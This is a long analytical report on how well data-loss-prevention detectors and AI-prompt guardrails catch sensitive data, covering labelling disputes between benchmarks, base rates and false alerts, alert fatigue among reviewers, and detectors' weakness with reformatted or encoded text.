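The last column is hard to interpret as a failure, because a date on its own could be a birthday or an invoice date, and a detector that flagged every date would be a nuisance. But when the clue comes after the value, the text contains enough information to decide, so the drop from 0.863 to 0.705 is mostly the filter's error. Its address misses are also mostly errors, since it missed more than half of the addresses even when the clue came first.

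The filter found 96.5% of credential tokens in code files but only 71% of secrets in simple sentences that introduced them (the row for passwords and keys). An employee might easily write "the admin password is" followed by the password in a prompt, and the code benchmark overstates how often the filter would catch it.

### The same output under different labels

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on a benchmark's labels. Both work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of identifier, such as passport and card numbers, and had a language model relabel two benchmarks using those definitions. They then scored the same detector outputs against both the old and new labels.

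One of the benchmarks came from AI4Privacy, which also makes PII-Masking-300k. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the texts marked as positive by the original labels, the second set of labels, or both were positive only under the original labels. For example, the original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54% of the texts that both sets marked as positive, and in 0.24% of those that only the original labels did.

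Changing the labels had a very large effect on scores. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of Social Security numbers under the new labels and 24% under the original ones, with the same output. A detector from NVIDIA fell from 49% to 13%. A product comparison could report either score for a detector, depending on the labels used.

Some of Hsu and Berlin's labels are open to dispute. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the labels that Hsu and Berlin had removed, and agreed with the removal in 68% and 72% of cases. Many of the remaining cases were unclear or relied on national formats that a knowledgeable reader would recognise, such as a Swiss social security number. Their detector was also trained on labels that follow the same definitions, which gives it an advantage over other detectors when they are scored against Hsu and Berlin's labels.

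They could still measure skill by looking only at the texts that both sets of labels marked as positive. In English texts containing card, Social Security or tax numbers, their detector found practically all of the agreed cases and NVIDIA's found 66%. Since nobody disputes those labels, the missing third is a real weakness of NVIDIA's detector. (When rival detectors missed an identifier, they had usually put it in the wrong category, for instance by calling a card number a tax number. This matters less to a company that masks every category than to one that blocks some and only logs others.)

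Before measuring recall on the benchmarks, Hsu and Berlin also adjusted each detector so that, in every category, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. This stops a detector from gaining recall by flagging everything. However, the recall figures come from synthetic text, so they don't show how many real disclosures the detectors would find.

A detector can also score badly because a benchmark includes categories it was never designed to find. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten datasets into one benchmark with 48 categories. The best system was Presidio, a free detector originally developed by Microsoft, which had an F1 of 0.14 and found nothing in most categories. In Uppala's tests, Presidio scored 0.43 on data from AI4Privacy, which is still poor but about three times as high. The 0.14 is a poor measure of how well Presidio finds the data it does look for,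 though it would be a fair concern for a company that needs all 48 categories.

### Tests on real documents

*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Tonic.ai, 2026), published the day after OpenAI released the filter, tested it on more than 500 real documents, including web pages, health records, legal documents and transcripts of customer service calls. With default settings, the filter found 10% of the personal data on the web pages and 38% in the health records. Its precision was much higher, between 77% and 85% depending on the type of document.

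Tonic sells a competing product, Textual, which had F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.99, against 0.18 to 0.65 for the filter. The labels follow Tonic's view of what counts as personal data, and Tonic trained Textual on data labelled the same way, so Textual's lead is partly due to having learned Tonic's labelling rules. NVIDIA's detector had a similar advantage in Hsu and Berlin's study. One benchmark didn't label internet addresses inside web links, and the detector, which was trained on data from the same source, missed many of them too. Its recall on internet addresses was 99.5% under the original labels and 72% after Hsu and Berlin labelled those cases.

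Tonic illustrates the filter's misses with invented examples modelled on real misses, and some of these examples look like disagreements about labelling. In one, the filter finds a woman's name and phone number on a company's contact page but misses the email address for customer orders. Tonic suggests that the ".co.uk" ending caused the miss. But OpenAI's definition covers only email addresses that people use for personal communication or that identify a private person, so it excludes an address for orders. In another example, a call centre agent mentions "a Visa ending in 4427", and the filter flags nothing. OpenAI's definition doesn't make clear whether four digits of a card number are sensitive, but under Hsu and Berlin's definition they are.

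Comparing Tonic's results with Uppala's shows more clearly how labels affect the scores. Uppala scored exact passages, while OpenAI and Tonic scored tokens, so small differences in this table mean little.

| Text | Tester | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k (synthetic) | OpenAI | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SPY medical questions (synthetic) | Uppala | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Financial documents in English (synthetic) | Uppala | 0.64 | 0.49 |
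| Health records (real) | Tonic.ai | 0.77–0.85 | 0.38 |
| Web pages (real) | Tonic.ai | 0.77–0.85 | 0.10 |

Uppala and Tonic tested the same model, but Uppala concluded that the filter generally flags too much and Tonic that it flags too little. SPY's labels are narrower than the filter's definitions, which makes the filter appear to flag too much, while Tonic's labels seem to be broader, which makes it appear to miss more. Financial documents were an exception to the over-flagging in Uppala's study. In them, the filter caught formatted items such as account numbers but missed personal details in running text, such as the name of someone's employer.

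Differences between Tonic's labels and OpenAI's definitions probably can't explain all of Tonic's result. Even if half of the labelled items on the web pages fell outside OpenAI's definitions, and all of the filter's correct detections were in the other half, its recall on that half would be only 20%.

Tonic also retrained the filter on its own labelled documents, which gives a rough way to separate errors caused by different labelling rules from failures to recognise personal data. A model should be able to learn a new labelling rule from fairly few examples, as the filter did with SPY, but should need far more to recognise many unusual forms of personal data. On health records, the filter reached an F1 of 0.92 after 500 documents and matched Textual after 2,000, so different rules may account for much of the original gap there. On web pages, it reached only 0.45 after 500 documents and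 0.82 after 10,000, still ten points behind Textual, which suggests it was failing to recognise personal data. Tonic attributes this result to the variety of real pages, which contain forum usernames, disguised contact details and international formats.

A company could also try to raise recall by changing the filter's decoder settings. Tonic tried 30 settings on four short examples containing 15 sensitive items. With the most aggressive settings, the filter found 14 of them, but it made five times as many predictions as before and labelled words such as "our" and "please" as people's names. Four examples chosen to show the filter's failures are too few to establish a general rate, but they suggest that changing the settings is a crude way to raise recall on text the model handles poorly.

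Tonic, which sells real, carefully labelled training data, concludes that good detection depends mainly on such data. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) provides some evidence against this, at least for legal and medical text. Its detector was trained entirely on synthetic text but had the highest F1 of the systems compared on real documents from those two fields. The detector's main weakness was precision.

### Old company files and commercial detectors

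Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested detectors on real company files and had no detector of their own to sell. The files came from US tobacco companies, which had to release millions of documents because of lawsuits. They date from roughly the 1950s to 2006 and include ordinary letters, invoices, forms and CVs. Larson and Leach ran four detectors on 1,773 documents in which people had marked the sensitive data, and counted how many of the documents containing a Social Security number each detector caught:

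| Detector | Recall |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.97 |
| Google DLP | 0.93 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.77 |
| Microsoft Azure's language service | 0.70 |

Detectors missed some Social Security numbers, even though their fixed format should make them among the easiest items to find. Larson and Leach traced the misses to the detectors' reliance on a keyword near the number. On some forms, "Social Security #" was a column heading far above the number, and some CVs gave the number in parentheses after a name, with no label. An employee who copies a few rows from a spreadsheet into a chatbot could easily leave out the column headings, so the number would also have no label nearby.

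Larson and Leach were looking for eleven types of data, and seven of them, including place of birth, marital status and health status, weren't supported by any of the four detectors. Several detectors could find addresses and phone numbers but couldn't tell an employee's home address from the company's.

This is probably the closest of these tests to ordinary office documents, but Larson and Leach measured only recall, so a detector that flagged every document would have scored perfectly. The detectors also read text that software had extracted from scanned pages, and extraction errors may have hidden some numbers. Modern files are easier for software to read and contain fewer Social Security numbers, since US employers no longer use the numbers as routine staff identifiers.

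### Language models as detectors

Davis (2026), in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (SANS Technology Institute), argues that enterprise DLP isn't keeping up with chatbots because most of it still relies on patterns and keywords. Davis proposes using language models instead, saying they can take context into account.

The available measurements only partly support this. Uppala asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to list all the personal data in each text. GPT-4o clearly beat the Privacy Filter on SPY's medical questions (F1 of 0.702 against 0.464) and legal questions, and narrowly beat it on financial documents. It lost on the three synthetic benchmarks that are more structured, including AI4Privacy's (0.543 against 0.855). Some of that loss may come from marking slightly different boundaries, which exact scoring counts as errors but which would often be harmless in practice.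 GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

*REDACT* (2026) tested more recent models on a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 of 0.636, even with credit for partial matches. Rule-based detection was weakest on the most sensitive data and on data that the text didn't state word for word, which is where a language model ought to help most. But Larson and Leach cite an earlier study of theirs in which several language models did worse than a pattern-based detector on plain Social Security numbers. A company with both kinds of data has good reason to use a language model alongside a pattern-based detector.

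These newer tests also cover almost nothing but personal data and credentials. Hart and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise confidential documents in general, but the newer tests do not. A high score on them is therefore little evidence that a language model would recognise news of an unannounced merger as confidential.

### Testing on a company's own text

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by labelling a sample of its own documents and running the detector on them. If the true recall is about 90%, the company needs roughly 140 sensitive documents to estimate it to within five percentage points either way (with 95% confidence). Of the 400,000 tobacco company documents that Larson and Leach examined, 4% contained sensitive personal data, so a random sample would need about 3,500 documents to include 140 sensitive ones. Social Security numbers appeared in at most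 0.6%, and measuring recall on those alone equally precisely would take a sample of about 24,000.

Labelling only the documents that a detector has flagged would be much cheaper but, as with incident records, wouldn't measure recall. A company could instead insert invented secrets into ordinary documents, which doesn't require a large sample. The result would depend on how closely the invented secrets resemble what employees actually write, a weakness shared by synthetic benchmarks.

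Whichever sample it uses, the company first has to decide what counts as sensitive. Larson and Leach's annotators worked from a written list of types that distinguished, for example, home addresses from business addresses. Five of them independently judged whether documents contained sensitive data, and their agreement was 0.918 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People can evidently agree fairly well when they have written rules. If a company buys a detector with fixed categories and its own rules differ from the maker's, some of the errors it finds will be disagreements about what counts as sensitive, which a more accurate detector wouldn't fix.

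## How many alerts are false, and what do they do to the people who handle them?

Even if a detector closely follows a company's definition of sensitive data, most of its alerts may be false. The share that is false depends largely on how rare sensitive messages are.

### Calculating the share of false alerts

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in a rearranged version of the earlier precision formula. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, correct alerts make up a share $rb$ of all prompts and false alerts a share $f(1-b)$. Dividing one by the other gives the number of correct alerts for each false one:

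$$\frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The ratio of true to false alerts equals the ratio of sensitive to harmless prompts multiplied by how many times more likely the detector is to flag a sensitive prompt than a harmless one.

Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring employees' use of AI, provides one estimate of the base rate. Its report *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) counts 579,113 sensitive items in about 22.5 million prompts and file uploads, or 2.6%. At that rate, 2,600 of every 100,000 prompts are sensitive. The earlier hypothetical detector, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, flags 2,340 of these and misses 260. It also flags 4,870 of the 97,400 harmless prompts, so 32% of its alerts are correct, compared with 15% at the earlier base rate of 1%.

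Raising recall enough to catch all 2,600 sensitive prompts would lower the share of false alerts only from 68% to 65%. Halving the false positive rate would lower it to 51%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and two break-ins leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 0.002%. Even with perfect recall, the software would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is.

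By Harmonic's count, sensitive prompts are about 1,300 times as common as the suspicious records in Axelsson's example, which makes it much easier for a guardrail to produce correct alerts. At that frequency, a guardrail that catches 90% of sensitive prompts would need a false positive rate of 2.4% for half of its alerts to be correct. If 1% of prompts were sensitive, it would need a rate of 0.9%. Those rates are demanding for a detector that reads free text, but they seem achievable.

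### How common are sensitive prompts?

Harmonic's 2.6% is only a rough estimate of the true base rate. It comes from the company's own detector, so it includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the detector missed. It is also based on the number of sensitive items, and one prompt can contain several.

Earlier figures from the same company are higher. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) reports that Harmonic found sensitive data in 8.5% of tens of thousands of prompts from 2024. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) reports sensitive data in 4.37% of a million prompts and nearly 22% of 20,000 uploaded files from the second quarter of 2025.

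Harmonic was probably looking for different things in the two datasets, so this doesn't show that risky behaviour fell. Most of the sensitive content in the 2024 sample was customer and employee data. In the data for the whole of 2025, 75% of it was code, legal text, merger data, financial projections and investment data. The 2025 data also includes about 6.2 million prompts to translation and design tools, which contained very few of the sensitive items. Without those prompts, the rate would be about 3.5%.

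Harmonic's detector flagged about 2.6% of prompts, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. For design tools the limit is about 0.06%, although a request for a poster is probably easy to recognise as harmless. The 5% in the invented example is therefore too high for this product, though it may be realistic for a guardrail that flags every name or date.

When a category of data is rare, a larger share of its alerts tends to be false. Harmonic found 5,903 credentials, such as API keys, or about one for every 3,800 prompts. At that rate, a credential detector with 90% recall and 0.1% false positives, Hsu and Berlin's limit for each category, would produce about four false alerts for every correct one. The table shows how this result changes with the base rate, assuming 100,000 prompts and 90% recall.

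| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 5% | 2,340 | 4,870 | 32% |
| 2.6% | 1% | 2,340 | 974 | 71% |
| 2.6% | 0.1% | 2,340 | 97 | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.026% (credentials) | 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

False alarms also add up across categories. A guardrail that checks 12 categories, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of harmless prompts.

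A guardrail's precision can even fall because the guardrail is working. If employees responded to warnings by leaving out half of the sensitive data, the base rate would drop from 2.6% to 1.3%. The invented detector's share of correct alerts would drop from 32% to 19%, although the detector hadn't changed. A manager who watched only precision might conclude that the tool had got worse.

### Three months of email alerts

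Faiz and colleagues studied 8,117 email incidents from 1,419 employees in an older DLP system. Only 852 of the incidents were real data loss. The true proportion may be somewhat different because the researchers partly synthesised the data to keep the results confidential.

The other 7,265 aren't all detector errors. Some of those emails presumably contained exactly what the policy was looking for, but went to someone who was allowed to have it, such as a payroll provider. The published data don't separate these cases from harmless text that happened to match a keyword. The detector may therefore have been right about the content much more often than 10% of the time. (There is an uncertainty in the other direction too. Faiz and colleagues write that they left incidents with the status "false positive" out of the training data, yet give 8,117 as the size of both the full dataset and the one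 in their experiments. If the 8,117 already exclude those incidents, real losses made up less than 10% of all alerts.)

Faiz and colleagues wanted to build a model to pick out the real losses for reviewers. The model received facts about each incident, such as the policy that matched, the number of keyword matches, the month, the recipients and the sender's department. It didn't receive the email's text, and the only information it got from the subject line was whether the message was new, a reply or a forward.

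Their first models were decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of simple questions about the incident. The best one was right about 97% of incidents in the test. That sounds excellent, but a model that always answered "not a loss" would be right about 7,265 of 8,117 incidents, or 89.5%, without finding a single loss. Recall and precision are more informative:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
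|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not a loss" | 89.5% | 0% | – |
| Best decision tree, with severity | 97.2% | 84.8% | 87.7% |
| Initial random forest, without severity | 94.2% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| Final random forest, without severity | 95.0% | 64.0% | 85.2% |

Each incident is rated high, medium or low severity before anyone reviews it. Faiz and colleagues found that this rating influenced the predictions more than any other field and worried that it was distorting them. They removed it and used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The first version without severity found only 54% of losses, and tuning raised this to 64%.

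The paper's abstract reports an average "true positive value" of 90% for the final model, which is easy to misread as recall. The figure is consistent with an average of two other results. About 85% of the incidents the model labeled "loss" were losses, and about 96% of those it labeled "not a loss" were not. The second percentage is high mainly because most incidents weren't losses.

If the final model performed equally well on all 8,117 incidents, it would flag about 640, of which 545 would be real losses. Reviewers who read only the flagged incidents would have 92% less work but would never see the other 307 losses. A company might reasonably accept those misses if its reviewers couldn't get through all the alerts anyway.

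### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Other security teams also get many alerts that are technically correct but of no practical use. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. The study covers attacks in general, not DLP.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these false alarms are "benign triggers", which correctly match a rule even though the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch off the rule because it also covered real attacks.

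In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. One respondent said about one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200. These are impressions from a small group, most of whom work at security companies. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem. The results are easier to reconcile if some analysts count benign triggers as false alarms and others don't.

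A more accurate detector doesn't reduce benign triggers, because the content in those alerts has already been identified correctly. The company has to change the rule or give the tool more information about its business. In one case the interviewees described, analysts investigated a large flow of data to another company before discovering that their customer had recently bought that company. A DLP system or a guardrail could raise the same false alarm about a newly acquired subsidiary.

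Some false alerts may come from the rules vendors supply with their products. Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* cites a 2026 survey of 307 practitioners in which 66% of false positives came from vendor-supplied rules. Vectra sells detection software, and surveys like this one collect practitioners' impressions, so the exact number deserves little weight. But a rule written for every customer would plausibly fit any one of them poorly.

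Security teams often deal with a noisy rule by adding exceptions to it. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for emails to the payroll provider would stop many useless alerts, but it would also suppress the alert when someone sends the provider the entire customer database by mistake. The exception might also remain after the company changed providers.

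### Do false alerts make people careless?

Axelsson expected people to stop taking a system seriously once half of its alarms were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, only research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later tested the idea on 51 people from a university. The participants played junior security analysts and judged 50 alarms about users who seemed to log in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. In one group 25 of the 50 alarms were false, and in the other 43 were. The participants did not know these proportions and received no feedback on their answers.

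| Median result | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups' difference in the share of real alarms caught was not statistically significant. The drop in precision from 80% to 33% was significant, but it is little evidence of carelessness because it follows mostly from the base rate. The first group's results imply that its members wrongly escalated about one in five false alarms. Someone with the same skill who faced seven real alarms and 43 false ones would have a precision of about 39%, close to the second group's 33%. Both groups judged about three quarters of all their alarms correctly.

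The extra time is better evidence of an effect on people. Participants who saw mostly false alarms spent an average of 21 seconds on each alarm, against 16 seconds in the other group. These participants may have had too few real examples to learn from, as Layman and Roden suggest, or false alarms may take longer to judge. Layman and Roden didn't compare the time spent on the two kinds of alarm.

The experiment lasted under an hour, so it can't show what happens after months of false alarms. It also didn't test the very low precision of some security tools. Layman and Roden cite a phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

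More evidence comes from daily work in hospitals and clinics, where medical records software shows doctors and nurses many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million care reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, that 112 clinicians received over three and a half years. Clinicians who got more reminders per visit than the median clinician accepted 16% of them, while those who got fewer accepted 27%. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance.

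Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to them.

These results fit the idea that people respond less when too many alerts compete for their attention better than the idea that people slowly become numb to a particular alert. However, clinicians are right to reject useless reminders, so if those with the most reminders also got the least relevant ones, they could have had lower acceptance rates without being any less careful. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more of the care reminders, which is the opposite of what we would expect if alerts competed for attention.

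The clinicians in the same study accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, describes a study of two large medical centres where clinicians overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue might explain the increase, or the alerts might have become less useful.

People who handle many false alerts may treat a real one as false too. In 2013, attackers stole card data from customers of the US retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues report that a new security tool had detected the attackers' software and raised an alarm, which one team passed on to another, but the second team took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, but a single case can't show how often false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones.

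### Who handles a guardrail's alerts?

A guardrail that blocks a prompt or warns the user doesn't need to create a case for a reviewer. The user deals with the alert immediately, which changes how many alerts each person handles.

Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) includes data from a browser security company that Akamai bought. The average user in this data had 36 conversations with AI tools and sent about five prompts in each, or 183 altogether. With the invented detector and a base rate of 2.6%, that user would get about 13 alerts, nine of them false. About 546 such users would send 100,000 prompts and trigger 7,210 alerts. A central review team working at 21 seconds per alert, the speed of the slower group in Layman and Roden's experiment, would need about 43 hours to make a first judgement on them all. Users who judged their own alerts at the same speed would each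 need less than five minutes.

Classic alert fatigue, in which a few specialists face thousands of alerts, therefore seems less likely with a guardrail that returns alerts to users. But some users would get more false alerts than others. The busiest 5% of users in Akamai's data each had at least 144 conversations, so they would each get at least about 36 false alerts if their conversations were of average length. These users probably also benefit most from the company's AI tools.

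Users often know things that a reviewer would have to find out. The employee who mentions Halden Freight knows whether the merger is still secret and whether the customer agreed to the use of her data. But the employee also wants to finish the task, and so has a reason to decide the alert is wrong. Clinicians are a closer comparison to these users than security analysts are, because handling alerts isn't clinicians' main job either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. A guardrail's warning similarly interrupts users at a bad time, just after they have pressed send. Users who get too many false warnings may click through them or switch to another tool.

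Chatbot conversations also often repeat the same information. If an employee spends 18 prompts improving a letter to one customer, a simple guardrail might flag the customer's name 18 times. Ancker and colleagues' results on repeated reminders suggest that this would be a particularly bad design. The guardrail could store the user's first answer and apply it to the rest of the conversation, but then one careless click would let the name through every time.

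When a guardrail masks text automatically, people may not have to handle any alerts. Its false positives are then harder to notice because they appear as gaps or substitutions that can make the chatbot's answer worse.

If a company records doubtful prompts and asks someone to check them, it has a review queue again. It may do this because it would rather not interrupt its staff, or because it is worried about deliberate theft and can't rely on the user's answer. The reviewers face the same base rate as email DLP reviewers, but email reviewers can also see whether a message went to a colleague, a supplier or a private address. If every prompt goes to the same approved chatbot, the recipient doesn't help to separate a leak from ordinary work.

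The alert queue will also be incomplete. In Akamai's data, 47% of conversations took place through personal identities rather than corporate accounts. Harmonic attributes 17% of the sensitive items it found to free or personal accounts. It could count these because its software runs in the browser, but a guardrail in a company's own gateway would never receive them. A short queue may mean that employees are careful or that they are using accounts the guardrail doesn't cover.

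### Can better models remove the false alerts?

Akamai, like Davis, argues that tools should judge sensitive information in context. A language model given the whole prompt may correctly identify a 16-digit number as an order number, or a name as that of a character in a story.

A better model could remove a large share of the false alerts. If it cut the hypothetical detector's false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% without lowering recall, false alerts would fall from 4,870 to 487, and 83% of all alerts would be correct. The base rate makes this difficult but not impossible, and Harmonic's flag rate implies that at least one commercial detector already has a false positive rate well below 5%.

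But a model can't infer every relevant fact from the prompt. Whether an employee may send a customer's address to a particular chatbot depends on the company's contract with the provider, the employee's role and perhaps what the customer has agreed to. A model without this information will keep producing benign triggers, however well it understands the text. The company can supply some of it, as PayPal does by setting a separate policy for each use case, but someone then has to keep those policies up to date.

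AI triage leaves the first detector unchanged and adds a second model to sort its alerts. Suppose a triage model did as well on the invented detector's 7,210 alerts as Faiz and colleagues' final model did on email incidents. It would pass on about 1,500 correct alerts and about 60 false ones, so 96% of the alerts reviewers saw would be correct. But the whole system would catch 58% of sensitive prompts instead of 90%, because the triage model would discard more than a third of the correct alerts.

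A language model that reads the text should be able to do better than a model given only the policy, the date and the number of matches. Hospitals have tried using machine learning to suppress unhelpful alerts, but the evidence is still limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, finds that the approach was feasible in single-site studies.

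A company can also avoid some of the loss by using the model to rank alerts instead of deleting them. Reviewers would start with the most likely leaks and go as far down the list as they had time for. They could read a random sample from the bottom to find out what they were missing. In Faiz and colleagues' data, about 4% of the incidents that the final model dismissed would have been real losses, so a sample of 100 would typically include about four.

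A triage model is trained on past verdicts, which may be less reliable than they look. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, found that analysts often identified real threats correctly but had great difficulty justifying their decisions with accurate evidence. A model could still learn from correct verdicts without good explanations, but when a reviewer and the model disagree, the company may struggle to tell which is right. And if reviewers habitually dismiss a certain kind of alert, the model will probably learn to dismiss it too.

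Companies can also reduce false alerts without a better model by raising fewer kinds of alert. Harmonic describes an organisation whose engineers were using 15 different coding tools. The organisation gave them an approved tool, set up detection across all the tools, and raised alerts only for actual credentials. According to Harmonic, credential exposure fell to zero, but this is a vendor's success story, and the detector may have missed some credentials. The approach still seems sensible, provided that the detector is extremely precise. Credentials appear in so few prompts that even a false positive rate of 0.1% would make most of the alerts wrong.

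## What happens when sensitive text is encoded, reformatted or paraphrased?

Detectors work on the characters and words of a text, so they can miss sensitive information when the wording changes but the meaning survives. For example, when someone reads a card number aloud and software transcribes it as words, a rule that matches 16 digits misses it, but anyone who gets the transcript can still use the card.

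People sometimes change a text to get it past a filter. The same changes happen in ordinary work when staff scan contracts, dictate notes, translate letters or ask chatbots to shorten reports.

### Files and images that the tool can't read

Encryption defeats every method that reads content, from a simple pattern rule to a language model, because the tool can't recover the text without the key. The company has to use other information, such as a sensitivity label, to decide whether the file may leave. Microsoft's *MC791881*, a notice to customers about its DLP product, describes an update that reads the labels on some protected files.

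Unsupported formats are easier to fix. The same update raised the number of file types that the product scans on Windows devices from 40 to over 100. For the rest, Microsoft's *MC1035708* announced a rule in 2025 that restricts any file the tool can't scan. This rule doesn't depend on recognising anything, but it will also restrict many harmless files if staff regularly use unusual formats.

Data loss prevention software needs optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the text in an image into text it can check. Before a 2026 update, the part of Microsoft's product that runs on employees' devices skipped images embedded in documents (Microsoft, 2026), so a scanned passport pasted into a Word file would have gone through unchecked. OCR closes most of this gap, but Microsoft charges for each image, which gives companies a reason to limit its use. Guardrails that check only typed text have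 the same gap, because many chatbots can read screenshots.

A scan can also fail on a file that the tool normally supports. Another notice from Microsoft (2026) describes a condition that detects scans that timed out, hit a processing limit or failed with another error. It is off by default, and Microsoft warns that switching it on may increase alerts because these failures previously went undetected. PayPal's gateway is stricter and doesn't send a prompt when its check can't finish. This is safer, but it means that every fault in the checker interrupts someone's work.

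Another option is to detect the encoding itself instead of trying to read the encoded text. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* describes a rule that raises an alert when an AI program encodes data or splits it into pieces and then uses the network. Elastic calls this behaviour highly suspicious. It may be a good sign of theft on some machines, but ordinary software also encodes files before sending them, so the rule could raise many false alarms on programmers' machines.

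### Unusual characters, spacing and number formats

Small changes to a text disrupt exact data matching the most, because one changed character produces a completely different hash. Fingerprinting loses only the sequences that contain the change, and the winnowing method ignores spaces and punctuation. *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues) uses sequence alignment, which lines up two texts while allowing for insertions and deletions, to find long sensitive passages that no longer match exactly.

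Token classifiers ought to tolerate more variation because they also use the surrounding words. OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter on synthetic examples in which the format of the personal data was unusual:

| Change | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| Letters spelled with a phonetic alphabet | 115 | 0.694 | 0.273 |
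| Line breaks inside the value | 219 | 0.812 | 0.453 |
| Look-alike characters | 247 | 0.907 | 0.824 |
| Separators in email and web addresses written as words | 85 | 0.976 | 0.561 |

The filter missed over a third of the data with unusual spacing and almost none of the email and web addresses with worded separators. But OpenAI didn't publish results for the same examples in their normal format, so the table doesn't show how much each change lowered recall. The rows also contain different kinds of data. In the earlier test, which used plain sentences with a clue before the value, the filter found all of the email addresses but only 71% of the passwords and keys. If many of the spacing examples contain access keys, as the published one does, some of those misses would probably have happened with normal spacing too.

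Precision fell because phonetic alphabets contain words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", which the filter can mistake for people's names, and because a web address broken across several lines can leave fragments that look like names. A company that masks text automatically would hide some harmless words in these cases, which is usually better than missing the address.

The filter also had trouble with misleading context. Its recall was 0.687 on 178 examples in which the text described a recognisably personal value as something harmless. A detector that uses context to avoid false alarms can miss personal data when that context is misleading. A checksum rule would still find a valid card number, although its confidence might be lower without a card-related keyword.

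*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compares detection in messy and normal text, which the Privacy Filter tests do not. It tested three detectors on 100 tidy synthetic examples and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or informal language. The table shows recall for Presidio, which mainly uses patterns for structured data, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal data.

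| | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| Phone numbers | 0.800 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Card numbers | 0.900 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.543 |
| Locations | 0.725 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.471 |

Presidio missed email addresses spelled out in words, phone numbers with extensions, and card numbers with unusual spacing, as one would expect from pattern matching. Its perfect result on Social Security numbers suggests that messy surrounding text doesn't affect pattern matching much if the number itself keeps its format.

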